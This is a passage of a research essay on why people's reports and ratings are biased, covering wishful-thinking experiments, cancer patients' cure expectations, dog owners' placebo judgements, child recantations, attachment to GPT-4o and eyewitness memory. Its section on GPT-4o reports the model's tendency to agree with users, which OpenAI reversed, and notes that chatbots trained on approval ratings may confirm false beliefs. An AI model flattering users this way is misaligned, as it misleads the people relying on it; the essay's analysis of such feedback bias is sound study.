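Across the four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. When there was no threat, accuracy was between the two figures, and in the dot experiment it almost exactly matched their average. The threat had therefore moved answers toward "safe", which made people more accurate when the pattern was safe and less accurate when it wasn't. If fear had simply made them careless, the errors would have been random. The effect didn't depend on people believing that their answers could prevent a loss. The gap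 in accuracy was 8.3 points among the 81% who understood that their answers couldn't do so and 9.7 points among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance.

As the models predict, people deceived themselves more when the evidence was less clear. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.4 points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest. But other results count against the idea that people weigh the pros and cons of deceiving themselves. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made participants more anxious without clearly increasing wishful thinking. In the first three experiments, accuracy prizes up to 200 times larger made people slower and, by their own account, more attentive, but didn't reduce the gap.

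The dot task differed because participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Among those who sometimes counted, a larger prize did reduce wishful thinking. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no clear sign of wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception may take no effort up to a limit set by the evidence and be impossible beyond it. That would explain why larger prizes reduced wishful thinking only in people who could look more closely. A patient with only his symptoms to go on can't look more closely until he has a test.

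The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half of its 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared, while the others started with nothing and gained 50p for a certain pattern. The possible earnings were the same, but people facing losses favoured the safe answer by about 14 points, while people hoping for gains leaned about 5 points against the answer they hoped for. Some of the second group may have been hedging by answering that they hadn't seen the winning pattern, which kept a chance of an accuracy bonus in case they gained nothing. Even so, the contrast suggests that dread distorts belief more than the hope of a prize does.

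People also differed in ways that lasted throughout an experiment. Most leaned towards the safe answer, but some leaned towards the dangerous one, perhaps to protect themselves from disappointment.

We can't apply these effect sizes to patients. The threats were small and over in seconds, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Participants also couldn't do anything to prevent the shock or loss, whereas the man can book a test. The researchers leave open whether having something useful to do reduces wishful thinking.

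Outside the laboratory, it is harder to show that people believe something because they want it to be true. Engelmann and colleagues describe research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. They were optimistic about their chances before testing and reluctant to take the test. Denial would produce this pattern, but the researchers could not vary how much people wanted to be healthy, so the optimism could have had another cause.

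### Patients who expect a cure

Patients' beliefs are easier to check in studies of advanced cancer, because doctors know that treatment can't cure some diagnoses. *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,193 Americans with lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread when doctors found it. All had chosen chemotherapy, which could extend their lives by weeks or months or ease their symptoms. Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers phoned to ask how likely they had thought it was, after talking with their doctors, that chemotherapy would cure them.

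The correct answer was "not at all likely", but 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave some other response. Patients who had finished their first course of chemotherapy were not significantly more accurate than those who hadn't, after adjusting for other differences between patients.

The patients in that study received their diagnoses between 2003 and 2005, and treatment has improved since. Agarwal, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers*, asked 135 patients at a New York cancer centre a similar question. Doctors on the research team read each patient's records, decided whether the treatment was meant to cure, and compared their decision with the patient's answer. They found that 48% of patients were accurate, including 63% of those with stage I to III cancer and 35% of those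 with stage IV cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body.

The stage IV figure is a better guide to unrealistic optimism than the overall figure, which includes many patients who could be cured. An inaccurate answer from those patients would usually be too pessimistic. Beliefs also changed in both directions. Of 38 patients who were inaccurate at first and answered again later, 15 had become accurate, while 7 of the 35 who were accurate at first had become inaccurate.

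In Vienna, the EXPECT trial questioned 101 patients after they had seen their oncologist and before their first treatment. *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients* (Minichsdorfer, Zeller and colleagues, 2020) reports that 26 of 30 patients on palliative chemotherapy, which aims to extend life or relieve symptoms, moderately or strongly believed that it would cure them. The group is small, and a table in the paper lists only 25 palliative patients for the same question. These patients were still less hopeful than those whose treatment was meant to cure, averaging 3.2 against 3.8 on a four-point scale, so they recognised to some extent that their situation was different.

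### Uninformed, misunderstood or only hoping

None of these surveys proves that wishful thinking caused the error. The simplest alternative explanation is that nobody told the patients the truth. Weeks and colleagues did not record what doctors said, but they cite earlier studies in which oncologists usually told patients that their disease was incurable. They also cite research in which doctors and patients moved quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule, and the planning encouraged false optimism. A doctor can state the prognosis once and then spend the rest of the appointment on details that make it easy to forget.

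Telling patients about their prognosis does seem to help. *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* (Young, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a review of 20 studies, describes one in which patients were more accurate about their life expectancy if their doctors discussed it early. But poor communication is unlikely to be the only reason patients' expectations are inaccurate.

The best evidence on this comes from *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, a 2022 study at a Brazilian cancer hospital. Paiva, Teixeira and colleagues interviewed 90 patients with incurable cancer, and their oncologists, straight after an appointment at which the disease was found to have worsened. Only 35% of patients said they had received information about their prognosis that day. Just 15.5% said their oncologist had given a complete cure as the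 goal of treatment, yet 73% put their own chance of being cured above 50%. So at least half the patients thought they would probably be cured but did not report that their doctor was aiming for a cure. Their optimism came from something other than a doctor's promise, though the doctor's silence may have allowed it.

Patients and researchers may also have understood the question differently. Weeks and colleagues counted "a little likely" as inaccurate, along with "don't know" and refusals to answer. The results changed little when they reclassified the last two as accurate. *Assessment Tools to Examine Illness Understanding in Patients with Advanced Cancer* shows how much the wording varies between trials. Patients in one trial answered yes or no to whether a goal of treatment was to get rid of all the cancer. Patients in another estimated the chance that the cancer would go away and never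 come back, and only 0% counted as accurate.

The wording of the question may explain some very large differences in results. In *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, patients could choose several things they expected from treatment. At the first cycle, 28% of those under 70 and 7% of those aged 70 or over chose a cure, far fewer than in the studies that asked patients to rate its likelihood. The studies involved different patients in different places, so we can't attribute the whole difference to wording, but a finding that most patients expect a cure depends partly on how the question was worded.

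Asking patients how long they expect to live avoids the word "cure". In a study of 58 patients that Young and colleagues describe, those on palliative chemotherapy expected to live for a median of 44 months but lived for 30. They were too optimistic, but right to expect to live longer than the median of 19 months that trial data suggested.

Patients may have been stating a hope, and this is the hardest explanation to rule out. A woman who says that she is "very likely" to be cured may not want to sound defeated in front of an interviewer. Weeks and colleagues assured patients that their doctors wouldn't see the answers, but they accept that a skilled interviewer who asked further questions might have found patients more aware of their prognosis.

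Kunda describes an experiment that suggests how hope and knowledge can coexist. People who had put a lot of effort into preparing for a test thought it more likely that they would have to take it, but they gave the same percentage as everyone else when estimating the chance for people in their situation generally. Similarly, a patient may know that her kind of cancer is incurable and still make an exception for herself. Vague labels such as "somewhat likely" also let wishes affect people's answers, because people can use them for quite different probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation, since Paiva and colleagues asked for a percentage and found the same optimism.

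At least some of the patients' optimism seems to be real belief, and they may be basing decisions on it. If they were only pretending to be hopeful, their answers should have little connection with their later care. Among patients who died during Agarwal and colleagues' study, 18 of the 32 who had been inaccurate at the start went into hospital in their last month, compared with 6 of the 26 who had been accurate. The numbers are small, and the groups may have differed in how ill they were or what support they had at home. Still, the result fits with research in Young and colleagues' review, where patients who expected to live longest were more likely to receive treatment aimed at extending life. No study here shows how much of the optimism comes from wishing and how much from poor information.

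### What satisfaction ratings measure

Weeks and colleagues also asked patients to rate their doctors' communication. The five questions covered how often the doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave as much information as the patient wanted, encouraged questions, and showed courtesy and respect. The researchers converted the answers to a score out of 100. The table gives the share of patients in each group who gave an inaccurate answer to the question about a cure.

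| Communication score | Lung cancer | Colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjustment for other differences, patients who gave their doctors perfect scores had 1.9 times the odds of answering inaccurately compared with patients who gave scores below 80. Weeks and colleagues infer that patients see doctors who sound more optimistic as better communicators, and warn that honest doctors may get lower ratings.

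This is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Each patient answered both sets of questions in the same interview, so a hopeful patient may have judged both the doctor and the chemotherapy generously. A patient who had accepted the bad news may have blamed the doctor for it, even if the doctor delivered it well. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know what the doctors said, and ideally to vary it.

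The other cancer studies are less useful on this point because almost everyone was pleased. Of the 60 patients who rated communication in Agarwal and colleagues' study, 58 said their care team always listened carefully, and all 60 said it always treated them with courtesy and respect. Only 48% of patients at that hospital had accurate expectations, so we can't tell from such ratings which patients had misunderstood. More specific questions may reveal a little more. In Vienna, Minichsdorfer and colleagues found that palliative patients rated the clarity of explanations lower than patients who could be cured, with averages of 3.6 and 3.9 out of 4. But the study didn't test whether the patients who had misunderstood gave the lower ratings.

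*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of about 52,000 American adults to compare patients by how satisfied they were with their care. The most satisfied quarter were more likely to go into hospital than the least satisfied, and their care cost more. In the part of the sample that the researchers followed for deaths, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of dying, with a confidence interval of 5% to 53%.

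The study doesn't show that satisfaction harms patients. The researchers adjusted for illness and earlier use of care, but a survey captures these imperfectly. People whose health is failing may see their doctors more often, come to depend on them and rate them highly, and then die sooner for reasons unrelated to the rating. Still, the study doesn't support using satisfaction as a stand-in for good medical results.

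Only the patient can say whether she felt able to ask a question or thought the doctor was listening. But she can't reliably say whether she has understood, because a person who has misunderstood usually doesn't know it. Asking whether the doctor gave her as much information as she wanted can also mislead, because a patient who wanted very little can truthfully answer yes. In the Brazilian study, 17% of patients wanted the oncologist to be concerned only with keeping up their hope.

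A hospital that rewarded doctors for perfect scores could therefore reward conversations that leave patients with false beliefs. Among the colorectal patients in Weeks and colleagues' study, only 15% of those who gave a perfect score knew that chemotherapy wouldn't cure them, compared with 28% of those who gave the lowest scores. A company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings runs a similar risk if users approve of answers that confirm their false beliefs. To learn whether the man with the bleeding knows he needs a test, the company would have to ask him.

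## When attachment colours judgement

A patient who misjudges her illness is reporting on herself, but parents and dog owners are reporting on a child or animal they usually love. This attachment can bias a report in two ways. People may see the improvement they hope for, or they may see a problem clearly and deny it because admitting it could mean losing someone they need.

### Owners of arthritic dogs

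A dog that gets a dummy pill doesn't know that anyone expects it to recover. If its owner reports that its limp has improved when it hasn't, the mistake is the owner's. Vets call this the caregiver placebo effect.

Conzemius and Evans (2012), in *Caregiver placebo effect for dogs with lameness from osteoarthritis*, measured the effect in 58 arthritic dogs given the placebo in a drug trial. Neither the owners nor the vets knew which dogs got the drug. Over six weeks they judged whether each dog was better, worse or unchanged. The dogs also walked across a force plate, a panel that measures how hard each foot presses down, because a dog with a painful leg usually puts less weight on it. The table compares the force-plate results with the owners' verdicts, as reported in Whole Dog Journal's *Your Dog & The "Placebo Effect"*.

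| Change over six weeks | Owners' reports | Force plate |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 50% | 12% |
| Unchanged | 40% | 79% |
| Worse | 10% | 9% |

The owners tended to err towards reporting improvement. 29 owners saw improvement and 6 saw decline, while the force plate showed 7 dogs improving and 5 declining. If the owners had simply been bad at judging a limp, they should have wrongly reported decline about as often as improvement.

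Later researchers often quote a single rate for the effect. Castro, Elam and Duerr (2026), in *Evaluation of intra-articular injection of collagen-elastin hydrogel microparticles*, put it at about 45–57%. Conzemius and Evans counted owners as mistaken if they reported improvement in a dog whose gait was unchanged or worse, or no change in a dog whose gait was worse. According to the results section quoted in SkeptVet's *Caregiver Placebo Effects* (2012), owners made one of these mistakes 56.9% of the time. The abstract of Conzemius and Evans's paper gives 39.7%, which is the vets' rate for dogs at a walk in the results section, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong place.

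Either figure is consistent with the table. Only seven dogs improved, so at least 22 of the 29 owners who saw improvement were wrong, or 38% of all owners. The highest possible error rate is 59%. But owners who gave the same mix of answers without looking at their dogs would have been wrong about 47% of the time. The error rate therefore combines bias with ordinary inaccuracy, and the reports' lean towards improvement is better evidence of bias.

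It is harder to say how much of the bias came from owners' love for their dogs. The vets didn't live with the dogs, yet by the abstract's figures they made the same kinds of mistake 43–45% of the time. Wanting or expecting a treatment to work may be enough to cause the bias. To isolate the effect of the bond, researchers would need owners and strangers to judge the same dogs under the same conditions.

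Expectation probably influenced owners' judgements in a Norwegian trial that Jæger, Larsen and Moe (2005) describe in *Stratification, Blinding and Placebo Effect*. Vets implanted gold beads near the hips of 38 dogs and only pricked the skin of another 42, the placebo group. Six months later, 30 owners in the placebo group guessed which treatment their dog had received, and 22 of them guessed gold. Across the trial, owners who guessed gold also reported more improvement. Believing their dog had received gold may have made them see improvement, but owners whose dogs had got better for some other reason would also tend to guess gold.

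Owners and vets disagreed more clearly in a Finnish trial of fish oil. *An un-commissioned randomized, placebo-controlled double-blind study* (Hielm-Björkman, Roine and colleagues, 2012) describes how 77 dogs were given either fish oil or a corn oil placebo in their food for 16 weeks. In the placebo group, 38.9% of owners were happy with the result. The average score on the pain questionnaire completed by owners in this group improved from 17.1 to 15.0, while vets judged the same dogs to have got slightly worse. The force plate showed no significant change.

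The researchers asked whether the result matched what owners had hoped for, and an owner can be content with a dog that hasn't declined, so the 38.9% is not another estimate of the caregiver placebo effect. The owners in the placebo group were not especially credulous either, since only 31.4% guessed that their dog was getting fish oil, compared with 60.6% of the owners whose dogs were. In the fish-oil group 65.7% were happy, even though the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the trial's four main measures. Those owners may have noticed a benefit that the measures missed, or they may have smelled the fish oil and guessed that their dog was being treated.

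### Dogs that would have improved anyway

Owners are likely to enter a dog in a trial when its symptoms are worse than usual. If the symptoms come and go, the dog will probably be better a few weeks later whatever treatment it gets. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and an owner who reports the improvement is telling the truth.

*Effect of analgesic therapy on clinical outcome measures* (Malek, Sample and colleagues, 2012) reported that dogs given a placebo showed signs of improvement on every measure used, including gait. The researchers could not tell whether owner bias or regression to the mean had caused this. In *Does a placebo effect really occur in dogs afflicted by hip osteoarthritis*, Moreau, Lussier and colleagues (2013) objected that the dogs in that trial were too varied to support a claim about gait. They cited other research in which only about 10% of dogs on placebo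 clearly put more weight on the bad leg. Peter Muir, one of Malek's co-authors, replied that the gait improvements with placebo had not been statistically significant.

Regression to the mean seems more important in epilepsy. Whole Dog Journal describes three trials in which 79% of owners in the placebo groups reported fewer seizures, and 29% reported a drop of more than half. Owners may miss a seizure, but a seizure is much less open to interpretation than a slight limp. Many of these dogs probably joined the trials during a bad period.

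The timing of a first measurement can have a similar effect. Castro and colleagues gave active injections to all 35 dogs in a trial for painful elbows, so owners and vets knew there was no placebo. Owners' scores improved in both groups, but measures of gait and activity did not. The researchers attribute the better scores partly to the caregiver placebo effect. But owners had stopped their dogs' regular painkillers five days before the first measurement, which may have made the dogs unusually sore, and 23 of the 33 dogs in the analysis later went back on them. The researchers adjusted for the painkillers, but the trial was too small for the adjustment to settle why the scores improved.

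Owners don't always report improvement when their dogs are given a placebo. *Short-Term Effects of Meloxicam and Marine-Based Fatty Acid Compounds* (Kashemsant, Panitsillapakit and colleagues, 2026), a Thai trial of 203 dogs, found no statistically significant improvement in the placebo owners' scores over four weeks, though one mobility score came close. The force plate showed a clear improvement in 3 of 39 placebo dogs.

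### What a force plate can miss

The force plate is the standard of accuracy in all these comparisons, but it measures only how a dog walks during one clinic visit. An owner sees whether the dog struggles to get up in the morning or hesitates at the stairs.

In *Comparison of Force Plate Gait Analysis and Owner Assessment of Pain*, Brown, Boston and Farrar (2013) gave 68 arthritic dogs either carprofen, a common painkiller, or a placebo for two weeks. Owners, who didn't know which their dog was getting, reported a larger fall in pain with carprofen, and the force plate also showed more improvement. But the dogs whose owners reported the most improvement were not the ones whose gait had improved the most. Brown and colleagues concluded that owners were probably judging behaviour other than lameness.

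If the owners' scores had reflected only hope, the two groups should have improved equally, so the owners must have been noticing something real. They may still have exaggerated it, because hope could have raised scores in both groups by a similar amount without changing the difference between them. The lack of correlation doesn't prove that the owners' scores and the force plates measure different things, since noisy measurements of the same small changes can fail to correlate.

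In two acupuncture trials, owners' judgements also differed from measurements of how their dogs moved. *Assessing the efficacy of acupuncture as the sole analgesic* (Gong and Thompson, 2024) describes a trial in which nine dogs received real and sham treatment at different times. Neither changed the force on the dogs' legs, but eight of the nine owners could tell when their dog had received the real treatment. In another trial, 13 of 15 owners reported a marked improvement after acupuncture, compared with 7 of 16 after a placebo, but there was again no difference in gait. The owners may have noticed that their dogs were more comfortable, or picked up clues about which treatment they had received.

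Kashemsant and colleagues call the two kinds of measurement "complementary, but not interchangeable". That seems right, so whether an owner is mistaken depends on what she is claiming. If she says that her dog is putting more weight on its bad leg, a force plate can show that she is wrong, but it can show much less about whether the dog is enjoying life more.

### Parents as informants

Parents' reports raise the same problem, but there is no equivalent of the force plate to check them against. Clinicians who assess a child's mental health often depend on the mother's answers to a questionnaire, and researchers have suspected for decades that her mood affects those answers. According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, a depressed parent sees her child's behaviour too negatively. This bias would be the opposite of the dog owners' optimism.

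*Does Mother–Child Interaction Mediate the Relation Between Maternal Depressive Symptoms* compares the distortion hypothesis with a rival theory, that depressed mothers are accurate because they are more alert to problems. In that study, mothers with more depressive symptoms reported more emotional and behavioural problems in their children, but the children did not report more depressive symptoms. This fits the distortion hypothesis. But the mothers' reports also covered behaviour, and a child may behave badly without feeling depressed, or may not want to admit to feeling depressed.

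A depressed mother may have a troubled child because the child inherited some of the same risks. *The effects of maternal depression on their perception* avoided this problem by studying 222 children aged 9 to 12 whom Finnish families had adopted from abroad. On average, the mothers reported fewer problems than the children did, with scores of 0.25 and 0.38, and the size of the gap depended on the mother's depressive symptoms. Although these children don't share their adoptive mother's genes, they may still become anxious or difficult because she is depressed. The gap also doesn't show who is wrong, since a mother can't see everything that worries her child.

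Comparing parents' ratings with teachers' hasn't settled the question. *Factors associated with parent-teacher hyperactivity/inattention screening discrepancy* describes one study in which depressed mothers, but not depressed fathers, rated children's attention problems higher than teachers did. In another, mothers with depression disagreed with teachers less than other mothers did. Several studies link disagreement to parenting stress, but a stressed parent may be accurately describing a child who behaves worse at home than at school.

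*Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* makes the sharpest criticism, arguing that most of the evidence points away from treating such disagreements as mere error. Clinicians ask several people about a child because each sees something different, so treating every difference as bias discards the information they wanted. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular parent is accurate. To separate a mother's mood from her child's behaviour, someone without a stake in the answer would have to observe the child at home, where the mother sees him.

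### Children who withdraw an allegation

A child who has said that a relative abused her may later say it never happened. Sometimes the original allegation was false, but research on children who retract true allegations suggests that dependence on a family can change what a child is willing to say.

In *Filial Dependency and Recantation of Child Sexual Abuse Allegations* (2007), Malloy, Lyon and Quas examined the files of 257 children aged 2 to 17 in a large American county. Officials had substantiated the abuse in every case, and all the cases had reached the court that decides whether a child needs protection. At some point after disclosing the abuse, 23.1% of the children denied it. Children were more likely to do so if they were younger, had accused a parent or parent figure, or had no support from their other caregiver.

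These children are the least able to resist pressure from adults in the family, and they often have the most to lose. A child may find that her disclosure has sent her father away, turned her mother against her or put her in foster care. Withdrawing it may seem the only way to get her family back. Malloy and colleagues also tested whether false allegations could explain the withdrawals, and found no support for this.

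Substantiation is an official judgement and can be wrong, so some of the allegations may have been false. The 23.1% is also not a rate for all abused children. Cases reach this kind of court because of concerns about the child's safety at home, so the sample probably overrepresents children under family pressure.

A later study led by Malloy, *Familial Influences on Recantation in Substantiated Child Sexual Abuse Cases* (2016), compared 58 children who had withdrawn an allegation with 58 similar children who had not. Children were more likely to withdraw an allegation when relatives other than the non-offending caregiver said they didn't believe it, and less likely when those relatives did. Withdrawal was also more common when visits with the alleged abuser were recommended at the first court hearing. The researchers could not assign children to supportive or unsupportive families, so other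 differences between the families may have contributed. But the pattern is what we would expect if children were responding to the people they depend on.

A withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that an allegation was false, particularly when the child still depends on people who want her to take it back, but it isn't evidence that the allegation was true. Investigators have to look at what else supports the original account and what happened to the child between the two statements.

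### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

An adult who loses a chatbot loses far less than a child who loses her family, but some people do become attached to an AI model, and a company can withdraw it without their consent. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many people had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year. Users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers.

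Some users described the switch to GPT-5 as a bereavement. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, one told OpenAI staff that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that some people seemed more strongly attached to particular models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on had been a mistake.

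OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and acknowledged that some subscribers preferred its warmth and conversational style. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands of people. Users on free accounts could no longer choose GPT-4o, so the figure excludes any who would have chosen it.

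In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their work, while others wrote about it as a companion. Lai argues that OpenAI's decision to take away the choice of model helped to turn these separate complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts show why people objected, but not how common such attachment was, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to join the campaign.

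People who say they prefer GPT-4o may like its answers, or they may like knowing that the answers come from GPT-4o. Hiding the model's name helps to separate these two reasons. In August 2025 an anonymous developer built a website that showed visitors pairs of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without saying which was which. VentureBeat reported that a slim majority chose GPT-5, though a substantial minority chose GPT-4o.

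This suggests that GPT-4o's answers weren't better in a way most people could recognise, but it doesn't show that the protesters were wrong about their own preferences. Visitors chose to take the test, and nobody checked whether they resembled the people who were grieving. The developer had also told both models to write short answers without formatting so that they would be harder to identify, which may have removed some of the style that people missed. One short answer from a stranger's conversation also can't reproduce months of talking to the same model about a divorce. A fairer test would have the protesters hold long conversations with both models without knowing which was which.

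### Distortion or preference

Loyalty to a model isn't an error in itself. Someone may prefer an old armchair to a better one because she has sat in it for twenty years, and she isn't wrong about which chair she wants. If a company asks people which model they would like to keep, their attachment is a legitimate part of their answer.

Attachment distorts feedback when the question is about something other than which model a person prefers. Suppose loyalty adds 0.5 to the score a person would otherwise give any answer from GPT-4o. If she compares two GPT-4o answers, the extra amounts cancel. If she compares a GPT-4o answer with an equally good one from GPT-5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives GPT-4o a 62% chance of winning. That preference is accurate feedback if the developer asked which model she wanted to talk to, but misleading if the developer asked which answer was more accurate.

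Attached users might also hold back criticism. A woman who relies on GPT-4o might notice that it gives her bad advice about money but still rate the conversation highly, because she fears that complaints will give OpenAI a reason to retire the model. The children's withdrawn allegations make this conceivable but are not evidence that it happens, and the protests and the blind test can't show whether it does.

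A real preference can also have a bad cause. Some people may have grown fond of GPT-4o partly because it agreed with them, a tendency that became so strong after the April 2025 update that OpenAI reversed the update. Altman suggested judging such relationships by the user's own longer-term aims. He saw nothing wrong with people using ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach if it helped them towards their goals, but thought it bad if they felt better after each conversation while it led them away from what they wanted for their lives. This standard is better than dismissing attachment or deferring to it, but it is hard to apply because users who are drifting away from their goals may be slow to notice.

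## When stress and suggestion change what people remember

A witness to a robbery may describe the wrong man even if she has no reason to lie. Psychologists divide remembering into three stages. The witness first takes in part of what happens (encoding). She then retains it for days or months, during which she may talk to other witnesses or answer a detective's questions. Finally, she tries to recall it (retrieval) and tells the police and perhaps a jury. Stress can interfere with encoding and retrieval, and what other people say can alter her account at any point after the robbery.

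### Frightened witnesses

Much of the case that fear harms memory rests on *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004), which pooled earlier experiments and found that witnesses under high stress were worse at identifying people and recalling details. The effect size was −0.31 for both, which researchers usually call small to moderate. Stress did more to stop witnesses recognising a culprit who was in the line-up than to make them pick an innocent person when the culprit was absent. The effect of stress was also larger in studies that staged a crime than in those that caused stress in other ways.

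Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered during exposure to highly intense stress*, studied 509 people who went through mock interrogations at the US military's survival school, which prepares personnel for capture. Some trainees faced both a high-stress and a low-stress interrogator and later tried to pick each of them out of a live line-up. They correctly identified the low-stress interrogator 62% of the time and the high-stress one 30%. The gap also appeared when the researchers used photographs.

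Marr, Otgaar and colleagues (2020) point out in *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* that the trainees had gone 48 hours without food or sleep. Hunger and exhaustion may have widened the gap, but they can't explain all of it, because the same people were hungry and tired in both interrogations. The interrogations also differed in more than the fear they caused, because threats give a person something to attend to other than the interrogator's face.

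Training doesn't seem to protect memory from stress. Stoliker, Vaughan and colleagues (2020) reviewed 20 studies of police officers and soldiers, who gave less detailed and less accurate accounts of high-stress incidents than of low-stress ones, especially about peripheral details. In Marr and colleagues' survey, 64% of laypeople but fewer than 20% of memory researchers thought stress would affect trained professionals' memory less than ordinary witnesses'.

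### When the stress happens

Many eyewitness experiments test people within minutes of frightening them. In *Correcting myths about stress and memory*, Marr, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) object that these people are still stressed when they try to remember, so a poor score could come from stress while forming the memory or while recalling it. Researchers can separate the two effects by waiting a day before the test.

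*The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory* (Shields, Sazma and colleagues, 2017) combined 113 studies with a total of 6,216 participants and sorted the studies by when the stress occurred.

| When the stress occurs | Usual effect on memory | What changes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during the event | Worse | Memory improves if the delay is very short and the material relates to the source of stress |
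| After the event | Better | The benefit depends on the stress happening in the same setting as the event |
| Just before or during recall | Worse | The harm is greater for emotional material |

The exception in the first row matters for crime because a robbery is both the source of the stress and the event a witness has to remember. Marr and colleagues use this point against the psychologists Kathy Pezdek and Daniel Reisberg, who had called it a myth that high stress improves memory. They argue that the evidence is too mixed to say in general whether fear during an event helps or harms memory of it, not that frightened witnesses are reliable.

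In their earlier survey, 78% of 36 researchers who study basic memory processes agreed that stress during an event enhances memory for it, compared with 32% of 37 eyewitness researchers. The groups agreed much more about stress during recall, which 92% of the memory researchers and 86% of the eyewitness researchers thought harmful. About 80% of each group also agreed that stress during an event improves memory for its central details but not for peripheral ones. A frightened cashier might therefore remember the gun vividly and have little idea what the robber wore. She may also struggle to connect what she remembers. *Strong but Fragmented Memory of a Stressful Episode*, the title of a 2023 experiment, fairly describes that possibility.

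### Laboratory tests that found little effect

Recent experiments have measured stress more carefully and waited longer before testing memory. In *Facing stress* (Marr, Quaedflieg and colleagues, 2021), some participants alternated between holding a hand in ice-cold water and doing mental arithmetic, while others did a mild version of both. They saw faces during these tasks and again shortly afterwards, when the stress hormone cortisol should peak, and tried to recognise them a day later. In the first experiment, with 120 people, some also went through the stressful procedure on the second day.

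People who were stressed when they first saw the faces averaged about 80% correct, compared with 84% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a second experiment with 121 people, the stressed group did about one percentage point better on faces. Stress on the day of the test made almost no difference in the first experiment, where both groups averaged about 82%. The experiments had enough participants to detect a medium-to-large effect, but could have missed a small one.

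Staged thefts have given similar results. In *Effects of stress on eyewitness identification in the laboratory* (Price, Tottenham and colleagues, 2022), 129 people went through one of three versions of a stress procedure and then watched a video that unexpectedly included a theft. Stress did not affect their accuracy or their willingness to pick someone from a line-up. In *Non-linear effects of stress on eyewitness memory* (Gering, Johnson and Tredoux, 2023), a stranger walked into the laboratory and took the researcher's phone. When the thief was in the line-up, 4 of 14 stressed witnesses and 4 of 14 calm ones identified her.

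Gering and colleagues suspected that comparing only two levels of stress could miss a pattern in which moderate stress helps memory and severe stress harms it. In their second experiment, they told some students that a check had found plagiarism in the group. The moderate-stress group heard a stern warning, and the high-stress group also heard that the culprits would face a disciplinary tribunal. A day later, students tried to identify the woman who had delivered the report and another woman they had met.

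| Group | Picked the right person when she was present | Picked nobody when she was absent |
|---|---|---|
| No accusation (31 students) | 64% | 39% |
| Moderate stress (25 students) | 80% | 76% |
| High stress (19 students) | 63% | 53% |

The middle group did best, as the theory predicts. But these students didn't report feeling significantly more stressed than the students who had heard no accusation, so it isn't clear that stress produced the difference. The groups were also small, and students took part in sessions of up to ten people, so anything unusual about a session could have affected everyone in it. Gering (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Examining the Effect of Stress at Encoding*, had already pooled the line-up studies and found effects in both directions.

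These results are compatible with the survival-school findings. Cold water and a false accusation of plagiarism are much less frightening than an interrogator who seems ready to hit you, and ethics committees won't let researchers frighten people that much. Extreme fear probably makes faces harder to recognise later, while ordinary stress has no consistent effect. A worried chatbot user's stress is usually closer to the students' than to the soldiers', so it would be a mistake to assume that worry has ruined his memory of the conversation.

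Being upset while trying to remember is a more plausible problem, though the evidence on faces is also mixed. In *Effects of 7.5% carbon dioxide (CO2) inhalation and ethnicity on face memory*, people made anxious by breathing air with extra carbon dioxide were worse at identifying faces they had learned while calm. Marr and colleagues found no such effect when they used cold water and arithmetic to stress people. They suggest that stress harms unaided recall more than recognition. If so, these face studies may understate the harm to someone typing out three weeks of symptoms in a panic, who has to recall them unaided.

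### Details from other people

Witnesses also take in information after an event, and those who hear or read a false detail may later report it as part of what happened. This is called the misinformation effect. In a 1978 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, students watched slides of a car accident in which a red Datsun stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. The researchers then asked them a question that mentioned one of the signs in passing. When the question mentioned the correct sign, 75% of students later picked the slide they had seen, compared with 41% when it mentioned the wrong one.

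Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza (1985) showed that the usual test couldn't establish that a misleading question had overwritten a memory. In their experiments, people saw a man with a hammer, for example, and some then read a text that called it a screwdriver. When asked to choose between the two tools, 72% of those who had read nothing false were right, compared with 37% of the misled group.

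If 44% of people remember the hammer and the rest guess, half of the guesses will be right, which adds 28% and gives the 72% scored by the group that wasn't misled. If the text damages nobody's memory but everyone who has forgotten the tool relies on the text, the misled group will score 44%. That score will fall to 37% if a few people who remember the hammer assume that the researchers' text must be right.

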